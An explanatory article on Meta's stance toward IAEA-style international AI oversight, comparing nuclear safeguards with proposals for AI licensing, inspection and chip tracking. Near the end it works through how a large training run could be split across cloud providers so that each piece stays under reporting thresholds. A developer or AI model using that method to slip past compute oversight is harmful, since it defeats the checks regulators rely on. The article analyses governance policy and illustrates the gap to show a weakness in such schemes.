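# Meta's opposition to nuclear-style international oversight of AI

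## The nuclear model of AI oversight and Meta's place in the debate

Meta, the US company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is among the most prominent opponents of nuclear-style international oversight of advanced artificial intelligence. The proposal came to wide attention in May 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon spoke in favour of the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, became leading critics of central control. For years Meta also published AI models for anyone to download, a practice that some proposals for international oversight would limit.

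People on both sides invoke the nuclear system loosely, so it helps to know what the IAEA does and what it leaves to others.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, runs a system of declarations, material accounting and inspections called safeguards. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, the nonproliferation specialist Ian Stewart (2023) describes their purpose as providing confidence that states do not divert safeguarded material to weapons and cannot use safeguarded facilities to develop them. The IAEA's role is narrow, and licensing reactors is left to national regulators. Its inspection terms also differ between countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to safeguards, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open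 only the civil sites they choose.

A state first sends the IAEA an initial report declaring the nuclear material it holds. The operators of its plants then keep accounts for a defined and enclosed space, measuring everything that enters and leaves. At the end of the accounting period, an independent direct measurement establishes what is actually there, as the European Nuclear Society explains. The state passes the figures on to the IAEA, whose *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* has separate entries for the initial report, the inventory change report and the material balance report that closes the period.

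Inspectors then check the books against the plant. They count items, take samples and examine seals and camera footage. Much of the accounting comes down to one sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms on the right give the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The last term is the physical inventory, the amount the operator found. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* distinguishes countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from powders and liquids. For countable items, the result should be zero, and any other result signals a problem to investigate. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because no scale is perfectly accurate.

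Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium powder, receives 40 and ships 30. The books show 110. The year-end measurement finds 109.2, so:

100 + 40 − 30 − 109.2 = 0.8 kilograms unaccounted for

That could equally be theft, powder stuck in the pipes, or measurement error. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls the same sum the "inventory difference" and applies statistical tests that allow for measurement uncertainty. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5 percent or less, meaning that a plant where nothing has been stolen should trigger the alarm no more than about once in twenty tests. If the combined measurement error in the example has a standard deviation of 0.6 kilograms, the alarm threshold is roughly 1 kilogram (1.645 × 0.6). A gap of 2 kilograms would trigger the alarm, but a theft that left a gap of 0.8 kilograms would not, which is one reason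 inspectors do not rely on arithmetic alone.

If inspectors investigate a discrepancy and cannot resolve it, they report it through the IAEA's hierarchy to its Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency itself cannot shut anything down.

### What an "IAEA for AI" would copy

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, about AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. They thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. They wanted an international authority to oversee projects above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely a developer deployed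 a model and set the level of security around it. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme workable.

Some nuclear oversight procedures could be applied to AI fairly easily. A government could declare the large data centres on its territory. Operators could log the computing used in each training run, and inspectors could compare the logs with electricity bills and the number of chips in the building. Chips can be counted individually, so the recorded and actual totals should match. Trained models are harder to account for because copying one leaves the original in place. Guterres acknowledged early on that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross the world "leaving very little trace", and Stewart doubted that states would act together before they agreed on how AI might cause a catastrophe.

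OpenAI's founders proposed an agency with more power than the IAEA. It could restrict deployment, which would make it a regulator as well as an inspector. They did not explain who would be told of a violation or what would happen next. They imagined companies first adopting parts of the regime voluntarily and individual countries then putting it into law. Companies and open-source projects could still build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

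### Four proposals that share a comparison

Calls to treat AI "like nuclear" cover at least four different proposals, and someone can support one of them while rejecting the other three.

National licensing means that a developer needs a government's permission before it trains or releases certain models. Altman asked the US Congress for this a week before the OpenAI post appeared. Quartz reported that he wanted a new agency to license the development of large-scale models, along with safety standards and audits. The nuclear counterpart is a domestic regulator like the NRC, and this kind of licensing does not require foreign inspectors.

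An international inspectorate is the IAEA model in the strict sense. It checks across borders whether states and companies keep to limits they have accepted. It can do this without issuing licences, but only if governments grant it access.

A treaty can also ban some systems outright. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, said he would call on states to conclude, by 2026, a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law. In late November 2026 he was still urging them to start negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). OpenAI's founders did not want a ban on superintelligence. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

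A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among companies or states to develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, more slowly than each would alone. It does not permanently ban anything. The OpenAI post also suggested a slowdown, in the form of a yearly cap on capability growth backed by the new agency's power. Combining the slowdown with the agency probably explains some of the later confusion. In September 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for a slowdown, while Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted to continue at full speed, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

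The distinctions matter for judging Meta because opposing a slowdown does not necessarily mean opposing inspections, and Meta's leaders differed over which kinds of oversight they could accept.

### The proposal since 2023

Guterres took up the idea within three weeks. At a press conference on 12 June 2023 he said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency similar to the IAEA (The New Arab, *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*). According to the Associated Press account in Fortune (2023), he liked the model because the IAEA is based on expert knowledge and has some regulatory powers. He was less specific five weeks later at the Security Council's first debate on AI, where he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models, the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental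 Panel on Climate Change. These bodies do very different work, since the aviation organisation sets standards for states to apply, while the climate panel assesses research and does not carry out inspections.

The two AI bodies the UN has set up so far most resemble the climate panel, and neither is an inspectorate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments that first met in Geneva in July 2026, as allAfrica (2026) reported.

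Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has shown little enthusiasm for extending the nuclear model to AI. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, and asked how anyone could lump together developments in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage them. The article's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi came out against global control of artificial intelligence," 2026), is stronger than his quoted words. He also wanted common criteria, and wanted to work with leading AI companies, as the IAEA does with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom, to secure certain minimum guarantees. That is much less than OpenAI's founders had in mind. The interview is a single source, and Grossi has a stake in UN politics as one of the eight candidates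 to succeed Guterres.

Another of the eight took the opposite view. On 16 September 2026, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In an AFP interview published by the Lithuanian news site Lrytas as *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she said that the United States and China had to reach an agreement to protect humanity. She proposed no particular agency, so it is hard to tell which of the four proposals she had in mind. Her prospects are also unclear. Ten straw polls had failed to settle the succession by early December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

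A week after A-Baki's interview, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, addressed the Security Council. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the speech, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (Bengio), he said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and again that it is safe to deploy. He also said they should carry liability insurance and report security incidents under a common definition and through a shared mechanism. He called on governments to license frontier AI "like other critical technologies", including medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

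Bengio's nuclear comparison was with the power industry and its licences. In the speech, he presented international agreements as a guarantee for technical safety work. He also demanded that no company or country build a system capable of large-scale harm, which comes close to a conditional ban, but he did not ask for an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

Governments were split that same week. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that Canada and 19 other countries had issued a joint statement in favour of stronger oversight, while the United States rejected any push to regulate. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Guterres tried again on 23 November at a summit in Barbados, where he asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework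 for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight". The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Verification is the part of the IAEA's work that an AI regime would most need, so the plan keeps at least the outline of the nuclear model. AFP's reporter still called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream", given the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. That seems fair for the near term, because the US government is opposed.

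### Open weights

Much of Meta's disagreement with these plans is about what a developer does with a finished model. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, small enough to carry on an ordinary hard drive.

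A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells or gives access to the model. It can refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it. A developer that releases open weights publishes them for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. Meta usually calls its practice "open source", but strictly that term requires more, including the code, adequate information about the training data, and a licence that lets people use the system for any purpose. Meta's Llama licences did not meet the last requirement because they obliged companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

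The two camps were already far apart by 18 July 2023. That day, Meta released Llama 2, the first of its Llama language models licensed for commercial use, and Guterres spoke to the Security Council about a new UN entity.

### Who spoke for Meta

Three men made most of the company's public case. Zuckerberg has run the company since co-founding it as Facebook in 2004, and renamed it Meta in 2021. He controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so his stated position is in practice the company's.

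LeCun joined the company in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory and later became chief AI scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Bengio's view of AI risk is now nearly the opposite of LeCun's. LeCun argued constantly on his personal social media accounts, and his remarks did not always represent company policy, even while he worked at Meta.

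Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, handled Meta's relations with governments. He joined the company, then called Facebook, in 2018, became president of global affairs in 2022 and left in early 2025. Joel Kaplan, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, succeeded him.

Of the three, only Zuckerberg still speaks for Meta. LeCun left at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised €1 billion in venture capital in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He has continued to campaign as the head of a rival firm. At a trade fair in Paris in June 2026, he likened a US block on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models to a ban on the printing press.

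## Which forms of oversight Meta's leaders opposed and which they accepted

Meta's leaders took varying positions on nuclear-style oversight, responding to different proposals at different times. Some wanted more international coordination than the company's reputation suggests. The table also includes Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president for policy, who twice gave evidence to British parliamentary committees and addressed licensing directly.

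| Speaker | Date | Proposal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clegg | July 2023 | An international AI agency | Supported it in case AI became autonomous |
| LeCun | September 2023 | Common international standards | Supported them |
| LeCun | October 2023 | Regulation of AI research and development | Opposed it |
| Clegg | November 2023 | New AI regulation | Warned against premature calls for it |
| Sherman | November 2023 | Licensing of frontier models | Doubted it; preferred assessments by developers, open to a regulator's check |
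| LeCun | February 2024 | Regulation of products and deployments | Accepted it |
| Sherman | February 2026 | Greater global harmonisation of rules | Favoured consistency and informal cooperation |
| LeCun, after leaving Meta | June 2026 | A treaty against superintelligence | Rejected it |
| Zuckerberg | August 2026 | Early US government access to models in training | Proposed it, with no power to delay releases |
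| Zuckerberg | August 2026 | Export controls on chips | Supported continuing them |
| Zuckerberg | September 2026 | A coordinated slowdown | Opposed it |
| Zuckerberg | n/a | An IAEA-style agency | No direct statement found |

### Research, products and licences

LeCun wanted governments to leave research alone but thought they could regulate products. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," he told the Financial Times on 19 October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. PYMNTS quoted the interview in *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. The Decoder's account of the interview, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, says he warned against premature regulation, which leaves some room for later rules. On a panel in Cannes the following February,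 he called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "ridiculous". But *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that he and Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, agreed that regulating products and deployments was no problem.

If one company trains a general-purpose model and another builds a medical chatbot on it, a regulator following LeCun's distinction could set standards for the chatbot but would have no say over whether the first company could train its model. Altman's licensing proposal is the kind of oversight LeCun opposed. Bengio's 2026 plan includes both the kind he opposed and the kind he accepted, because it has separate checks before training and before deployment.

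LeCun's distinction between research and deployment is harder to apply to open weights. When Meta publishes a Llama model, it shares research and also gives other companies the main component of their products. If publication counts as research, a regulator can act only against the companies that use the model, and none of them can recall it. If publication counts as deployment, LeCun's distinction would allow a regulator to block Meta from publishing the model.

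The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Sherman's view of licensing in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Microsoft's Owen Larter had proposed licences for the developers of highly capable frontier models and for the operators of the supercomputers that train and run them. Sherman broadly agreed with Larter about regulation but said "I question a little bit" the point about licensing, which he thought only large companies could manage. He preferred to make developers assess their models against agreed standards before release, with extra requirements for models above a certain threshold. Developers would document this work, and a regulator could then review how they had done it. Baroness Harding, a committee member, compared the idea to company accounts, which follow a set standard but do not need the government's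 signature. Sherman said that was "exactly right".

Sherman's proposal is closer to nuclear safeguards than licensing is, because under safeguards the operator also keeps the accounts and an outside body checks them. But his regulator would be national, and he did not say that it had to finish its check before a release. A late check can still do some good with a closed model, but with open weights it may come after thousands of people have downloaded the files. Sherman accepted that an assessment might lead to a limited release or none, and he told the committee that Meta was "not dogmatic" about open source. Under his scheme, however, the developer would normally decide whether and how to release a model.

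### An international agency

Clegg came closest to endorsing an IAEA for AI. In the week Meta released Llama 2, he warned governments against "fragmented" AI laws and advocated an international agency to guide regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Meta's global policy chief warns governments against 'fragmented' laws around AI*. He wanted the agency in case AI became autonomous, which he did not think was close. In a BBC interview that week, he said that autonomous models did not yet exist and called current language models "quite stupid", as Taylor reported in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually...* (2023).

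The condition weakens the offer, because governments would have to agree on what counted as autonomy and then build the agency. The IAEA opened nearly four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. An agency that guides regulation might also be more like the International Civil Aviation Organization than a corps of inspectors.

Clegg asked most consistently for uniform rules. Later in July 2023 he told India Today that some new laws would be necessary and that he hoped they would be "more internationally collaborative", because the technology was bigger than any country or company, as Dixit reported in *'AI is bigger than any country or company,'* (2023). He sounded more reluctant on the eve of the Bletchley summit, when he warned against premature calls for regulation and compared public fears of AI to past "moral panic" over video games and bicycles, as Hogg reported in *Meta exec and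 former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to...* (2023). By June 2024 he was again asking for consistency, this time between the EU's emerging rules and international discussions, as Bertuzzi reported in *Avoid AI regulatory fragmentation, Meta urges EU and global policymakers* (2024).

LeCun also called for international cooperation when he testified for Meta before the US Senate intelligence committee in September 2023. He wrote in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that governments, and democratic ones in particular, urgently needed to cooperate on shared standards for AI and shared ways of governing it. He offered Meta's help with transparency requirements, safety mitigations and standards for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. He also praised the White House's voluntary commitments, which Meta had joined.

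LeCun's testimony is hard to fully reconcile with his interview a month later. Red-teaming standards can apply to a model before anyone has built a product on it, so they affect development. He may have meant that governments could set testing standards without controlling who does research. The testimony is probably better evidence of Meta's official position than of LeCun's own priorities, since he told the senators that his job did not involve developing policy.

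By February 2026, Sherman was more cautious about global rules than Clegg had been. In the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked the witnesses whether they would welcome greater harmonisation of regulatory standards worldwide. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft replied "Absolutely". Sherman had already said that consistency across borders "makes our lives easier", but he answered this question by talking about the international AI summits, where governments could share information. He said that informal collaboration would be critical, and acknowledged that this was a little different from legislation. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that both companies welcomed harmonisation, which makes Sherman sound keener than he does in the transcript, but it also noted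 that he stopped short of calling for binding global treaties.

In June 2026, LeCun flatly rejected the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal for a treaty against superintelligence. This fits his earlier opposition to restricting research, because banning superintelligence would mean restricting the research that might lead to it. But he had left Meta six months before, so his reply is not evidence of the company's position.

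### What Zuckerberg accepted in 2026

Zuckerberg's fullest statement, Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), does not mention the IAEA, an international agency or licensing. He has made no known statement elsewhere that directly supports or opposes an IAEA-style body. The closest he comes to taking a position on one is a general warning to be "skeptical of any proposals that lead to centralizing superintelligence".

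That warning may apply to an inspectorate, depending on its powers. OpenAI's founders wanted an agency that could restrict deployment, which would put decisions about who gets to use the most capable models in one place. Inspectors who only counted chips and checked training logs would not control any models. Zuckerberg was more specific about timing, writing that any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership. Requiring an agency to approve each model would almost certainly cause such a delay, but inspectors who worked alongside developers might not.

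Zuckerberg also proposed his own form of oversight, in which leading labs would give the US government intermediate training checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training, and supply engineers to help officials find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. This goes further than nuclear inspection in one respect, since officials could use the model as well as examine it, but they could not stop its release. Zuckerberg preferred close collaboration to "a rigid process and review timeline", though he allowed that American labs with a lead of more than a few months might sometimes do better to take longer over new risks. He also wanted labs to help law enforcement identify people who tried to misuse their systems.

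He accepted stricter limits on physical goods. He called export controls on chips the right strategic move because they had slowed foreign labs. To reduce biological and chemical risks, he wanted governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expected to be easier to regulate than the spread of knowledge. Nuclear safeguards work similarly, since inspectors track uranium and plutonium rather than knowledge. But export controls restrict America's rivals and leave Meta free to buy chips, whereas international inspectors would probably have to check American companies too.

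Zuckerberg said Meta was giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. He wrote that no one, including himself, should decide alone whether to deploy superintelligence. He encouraged other companies to adopt similar structures and thought an industry-wide version would help. The board's review could catch a careless release, but it is a weak check on Zuckerberg because he controls a majority of shareholder votes and can choose the directors. An industry-wide version might be stronger if it included outsiders, but he did not explain who would run it.

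The essay also discusses AI systems that improve themselves, which Zuckerberg said would "by definition" involve an AI directing and advancing its own goals. He did not consider this inherently harmful as long as people kept the balance of power. He said labs should monitor such a system's objectives and their ability to control it, and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if there was any indication of harmful behaviour. He did not say who would judge the evidence or whether adjusting could mean stopping. In 2023, Clegg had wanted an international agency for a case close to this one, but three years later Zuckerberg proposed leaving the response to the labs.

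### How far "rejection" fits

LeCun rejected controls on research, and his answer to Fukuyama was also a rejection. He did not oppose regulation in general, since he accepted rules for products while he was at Meta and asked governments for common standards. Clegg did not reject regulation either. He thought it was coming too early, but he supported an agency for a danger he considered distant.

Zuckerberg clearly opposed a coordinated slowdown. His objections to delay and centralization imply that he would reject an agency with the powers OpenAI's founders proposed, but he has not said so directly. He might accept a body that only verified what companies declared, but he probably would not welcome foreign inspectors in Meta's data centres, given his emphasis on American leadership.

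From Sherman's evidence in 2023 to Zuckerberg's essay in 2026, Meta opposed requiring official permission before release. It was interested in common standards, but in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its position on international oversight changed most. In 2023, Clegg and LeCun were asking governments to work together on AI rules, but most of the oversight in Zuckerberg's essay is for American labs to arrange with each other or with Washington.

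## The argument that AI is not like a nuclear weapon

LeCun objected to the nuclear comparison itself, whichever agency or licence it was meant to justify. He argued that AI is meant to help people, whereas a bomb is meant to destroy. He also argued that AI develops gradually through the work of many groups, so there is no sudden breakthrough for an agency to police. Finally, he said that today's systems are too limited to threaten humanity, which makes rules for them premature. These three premises are independent, and some have held up better than others.

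### What AI is for

LeCun made the point about purpose most plainly in February 2024, on the Cannes panel where he called the comparison ridiculous. AI makes people smarter, he said, "whereas nuclear weapons are designed to wipe out entire cities," as Wodecki reported. He was arguing with Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models. Brakel had said that humanity already treats some technologies with special care, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research.

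LeCun is right about AI's purpose, but that is a weak argument against oversight. He partly conceded this when he added that any powerful technology could be used for good or bad. Enriched uranium fuels power stations and research reactors, and the IAEA's job includes promoting these peaceful uses. The agency also inspects nuclear facilities because someone could use the same technology to make weapons, and supporters of AI oversight likewise worry that a useful technology could be misused.

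Rossi, who took LeCun's side, had a better objection, which was that nuclear weapons are one specific application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. If so, the proper counterpart to AI is nuclear technology as a whole, which is what the IAEA deals with. Her objection still holds as a point about the number of uses, since inspectors can visit the world's few hundred nuclear power reactors but not everyone who uses a chatbot.

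Brakel replied that he was claiming only that AI might lead to an existential disaster, not that it certainly would. LeCun preferred to ask whether humanity would be better off with AI or without it. Someone can believe humanity would be better off with AI and still want to reduce the risk of disaster, as most supporters of nuclear power do.

### Open models and bomb designs

When Meta released Llama 2 with open weights in July 2023, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had co-chaired a review of AI for the British government, said it was like "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this "complete hyperbole", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*. He said that other developers were releasing open models all the time, that 350 people had stress-tested Llama 2 over several months, and that it was safer than any other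 language model available online.

Hinton went further at a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024. He said publishing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain, because bad actors could then train the models further for their own ends. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he wanted regulators to stop such releases, although he thought a general slowdown was no longer feasible.

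In AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*, LeCun said that AI was not meant to kill people and that he did not understand the analogy at all. He said he would still favour open models once AI was powerful enough to affect humanity. His point about what AI is meant for does not address Hinton's concern, which was what strangers might do with a model. Clegg at least disputed how dangerous the model was. He was probably right about Llama 2, but his answer does not apply to stronger models.

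Hall's image is slightly off too. A bomb design is not much use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that countries with access to design information have often failed to build a weapon. Someone who downloads a model, by contrast, needs only moderate expertise to use it, because the expensive training is already done. In that respect published weights resemble a finished device more than a template, although nothing Meta has published is anywhere near as destructive as a bomb.

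### Gradual development

In January 2024, LeCun told TIME it was preposterous to imagine a gigantic computer taking control minutes after someone switched it on. He later said in Cannes that there is no "lone genius" who suddenly invents AI and turns on a robot that takes over the world. He repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, by then as head of his own company. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI domination of humanity is science fiction"), he said that AI evolves step by step in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

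This is a fair description of the past few years, in which AI has improved through many releases from several companies, but it is a poor argument against inspections. Nuclear weapons did not come from a lone genius either. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and thousands of people worked for years before the first bomb test in 1945. Safeguards exist largely to catch slow accumulation. Inspectors pay particular attention to "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. They would find a sudden leap much harder to catch than steady progress.

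The number of groups developing AI is a more serious difference. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* reports that Stewart pointed out that private companies dominate AI. The IAEA deals mainly with states, whereas an AI inspectorate would need access to competing firms that guard their methods closely. LeCun told the Cannes audience that an open community was doing the work and sharing its results, but in the same discussion he complained that major corporations were developing AI secretively. That secrecy is a reason for inspections, because outsiders cannot watch gradual progress that companies hide.

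### The objections from arms-control specialists

The best criticisms of the IAEA model came from people with no connection to Meta. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis 2023), published in June 2023 by the London think tank Chatham House, set out the technical problem. A country cannot build a nuclear weapon without special materials, such as plutonium or uranium enriched above 90 percent. These have measurable signatures, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is software with uses across society, so Afina and Lewis thought it difficult, if not impossible, to contain, especially as open models spread. They concluded that IAEA-style safeguards and verification would not work for AI.

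They also saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas everyone had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stewart likewise wrote that nobody had yet established a credible way for AI to destroy the world, though he wanted the search to continue.

Many researchers share these doubts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Most of those that analyze an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA model, including the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development and the lack of a shared shock comparable to Hiroshima.

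Meta can cite Afina and Lewis against copying the IAEA, but they supported other forms of oversight. They suggested regulating AI products somewhat like the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with staged launches, audits and comprehensive risk assessments. The agency must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, so this is closer to licensing than anything Sherman offered on Meta's behalf. They also favoured an international body modelled on the UN climate panel, or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise its radio regulations.

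### Chips and nuclear material

The strongest defence of the comparison is based on what inspectors would count, rather than on the bomb itself. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues proposed tracking them from the factory to the data centre, much as nuclear regulators track uranium from the mine onwards. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporting countries restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

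*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states verified three types of nuclear arms control agreement. Baker concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. These preparations are substantial. They include ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and a partial inspection system that governments could quickly complete if they found the political will.

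Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested using access to the best AI chips as an incentive for countries to join an international agreement and accept checks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states outside IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of these chips to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant.

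These proposals answer part of the objection that AI is intangible. Models are intangible, but training them requires physical hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling that hardware and matched several to IAEA practice.

| Nuclear practice | Counterpart for AI | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | A registry of advanced chips | Near-term | Chips are not radioactive, so smuggled ones are harder to detect |
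| Environmental sampling | Monitoring of electricity use | Usable now for coarse detection | Climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar |
| Limits on enrichment | Controls on the chip supply chain | Near-term | Chipmaking may spread to more countries |

Ansari found that the tools a treaty would most need are the least mature. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts its calculations. Nobody has yet built a working prototype. Developing the meters and getting them widely adopted might take six to eight years or more, so work begun in 2026 would finish in 2032 at the earliest. Governments could require the meters only while chipmaking remains concentrated in a few places. Ansari expects that to last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones, which leaves little or no time for delay.

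Evasion is also easier with computing than with plutonium. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations. A developer hiding a run of that size could in theory divide it among several cloud companies:

5.8 × 10²³ ÷ 10²² = 58 smaller runs

If the companies had to report only runs above 10²², and did not compare their records, none of them would report anything.

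A deeper problem with treating chips like uranium is that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so any threshold would need constant revision. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same, and IAEA inspectors use a fixed figure of 8 kilograms. The comparison therefore works for the largest training runs while they still need huge numbers of scarce chips. It works much less well for smaller models, and counting chips does not help recall a model after its release.

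Hatz argues that the nuclear precedent can be useful even where it does not fit, because we can also learn from its failures. In 1946 the United States presented the UN with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could easily raise the same objection to a chip agreement designed in Washington.

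### The jet-engine comparison

LeCun illustrated his third premise, about capability, by comparing AI to jet aircraft. In June 2023 he said that asking how to make AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one, TechSpot reported, citing a BBC article. He added that jets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe" and that he expected the same of AI, according to 21st Century Chronicle. That October, in a Financial Times interview reposted by Today in the Markets, he said that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925.

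The history of aviation only partly supports him. He is right that detailed standards have to wait for the technology. Nobody in 1925 could have written a useful rule on metal fatigue in pressurised cabins, which destroyed two Comet jet airliners in 1954. But governments began regulating flying before there were jet airliners. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law. In 1944, more than seven years before the first jet airliner carried paying passengers, governments agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the bodies Guterres later named as a model for AI.

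In Seoul in 2026, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets. He did not say who should enforce the standards. In aviation, governments enforce them, and jets became safe under a strict form of licensing in which a regulator must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers.

### From a cat to the Riemann hypothesis

How premature the rules were depends on what AI could do. In the Financial Times interview, LeCun said that debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat in its ability to learn. He explained why in the TIME interview, with a rough calculation. A language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes:

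Text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Vision: 20,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that models trained on text miss most of what people know about the world. TIME's interviewer objected that text contains the history of human knowledge, while the child sees mainly objects and rooms. The objection has held up well, since the volume of data is a poor measure of what a system can learn from it, and people have written down mathematics unusually thoroughly.

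LeCun also told TIME that current systems "can't invent new things". He used this to explain a RAND Corporation study that, as he described it, found these systems did not make it easier to plan a biological weapon. He added that future systems were "a different story".

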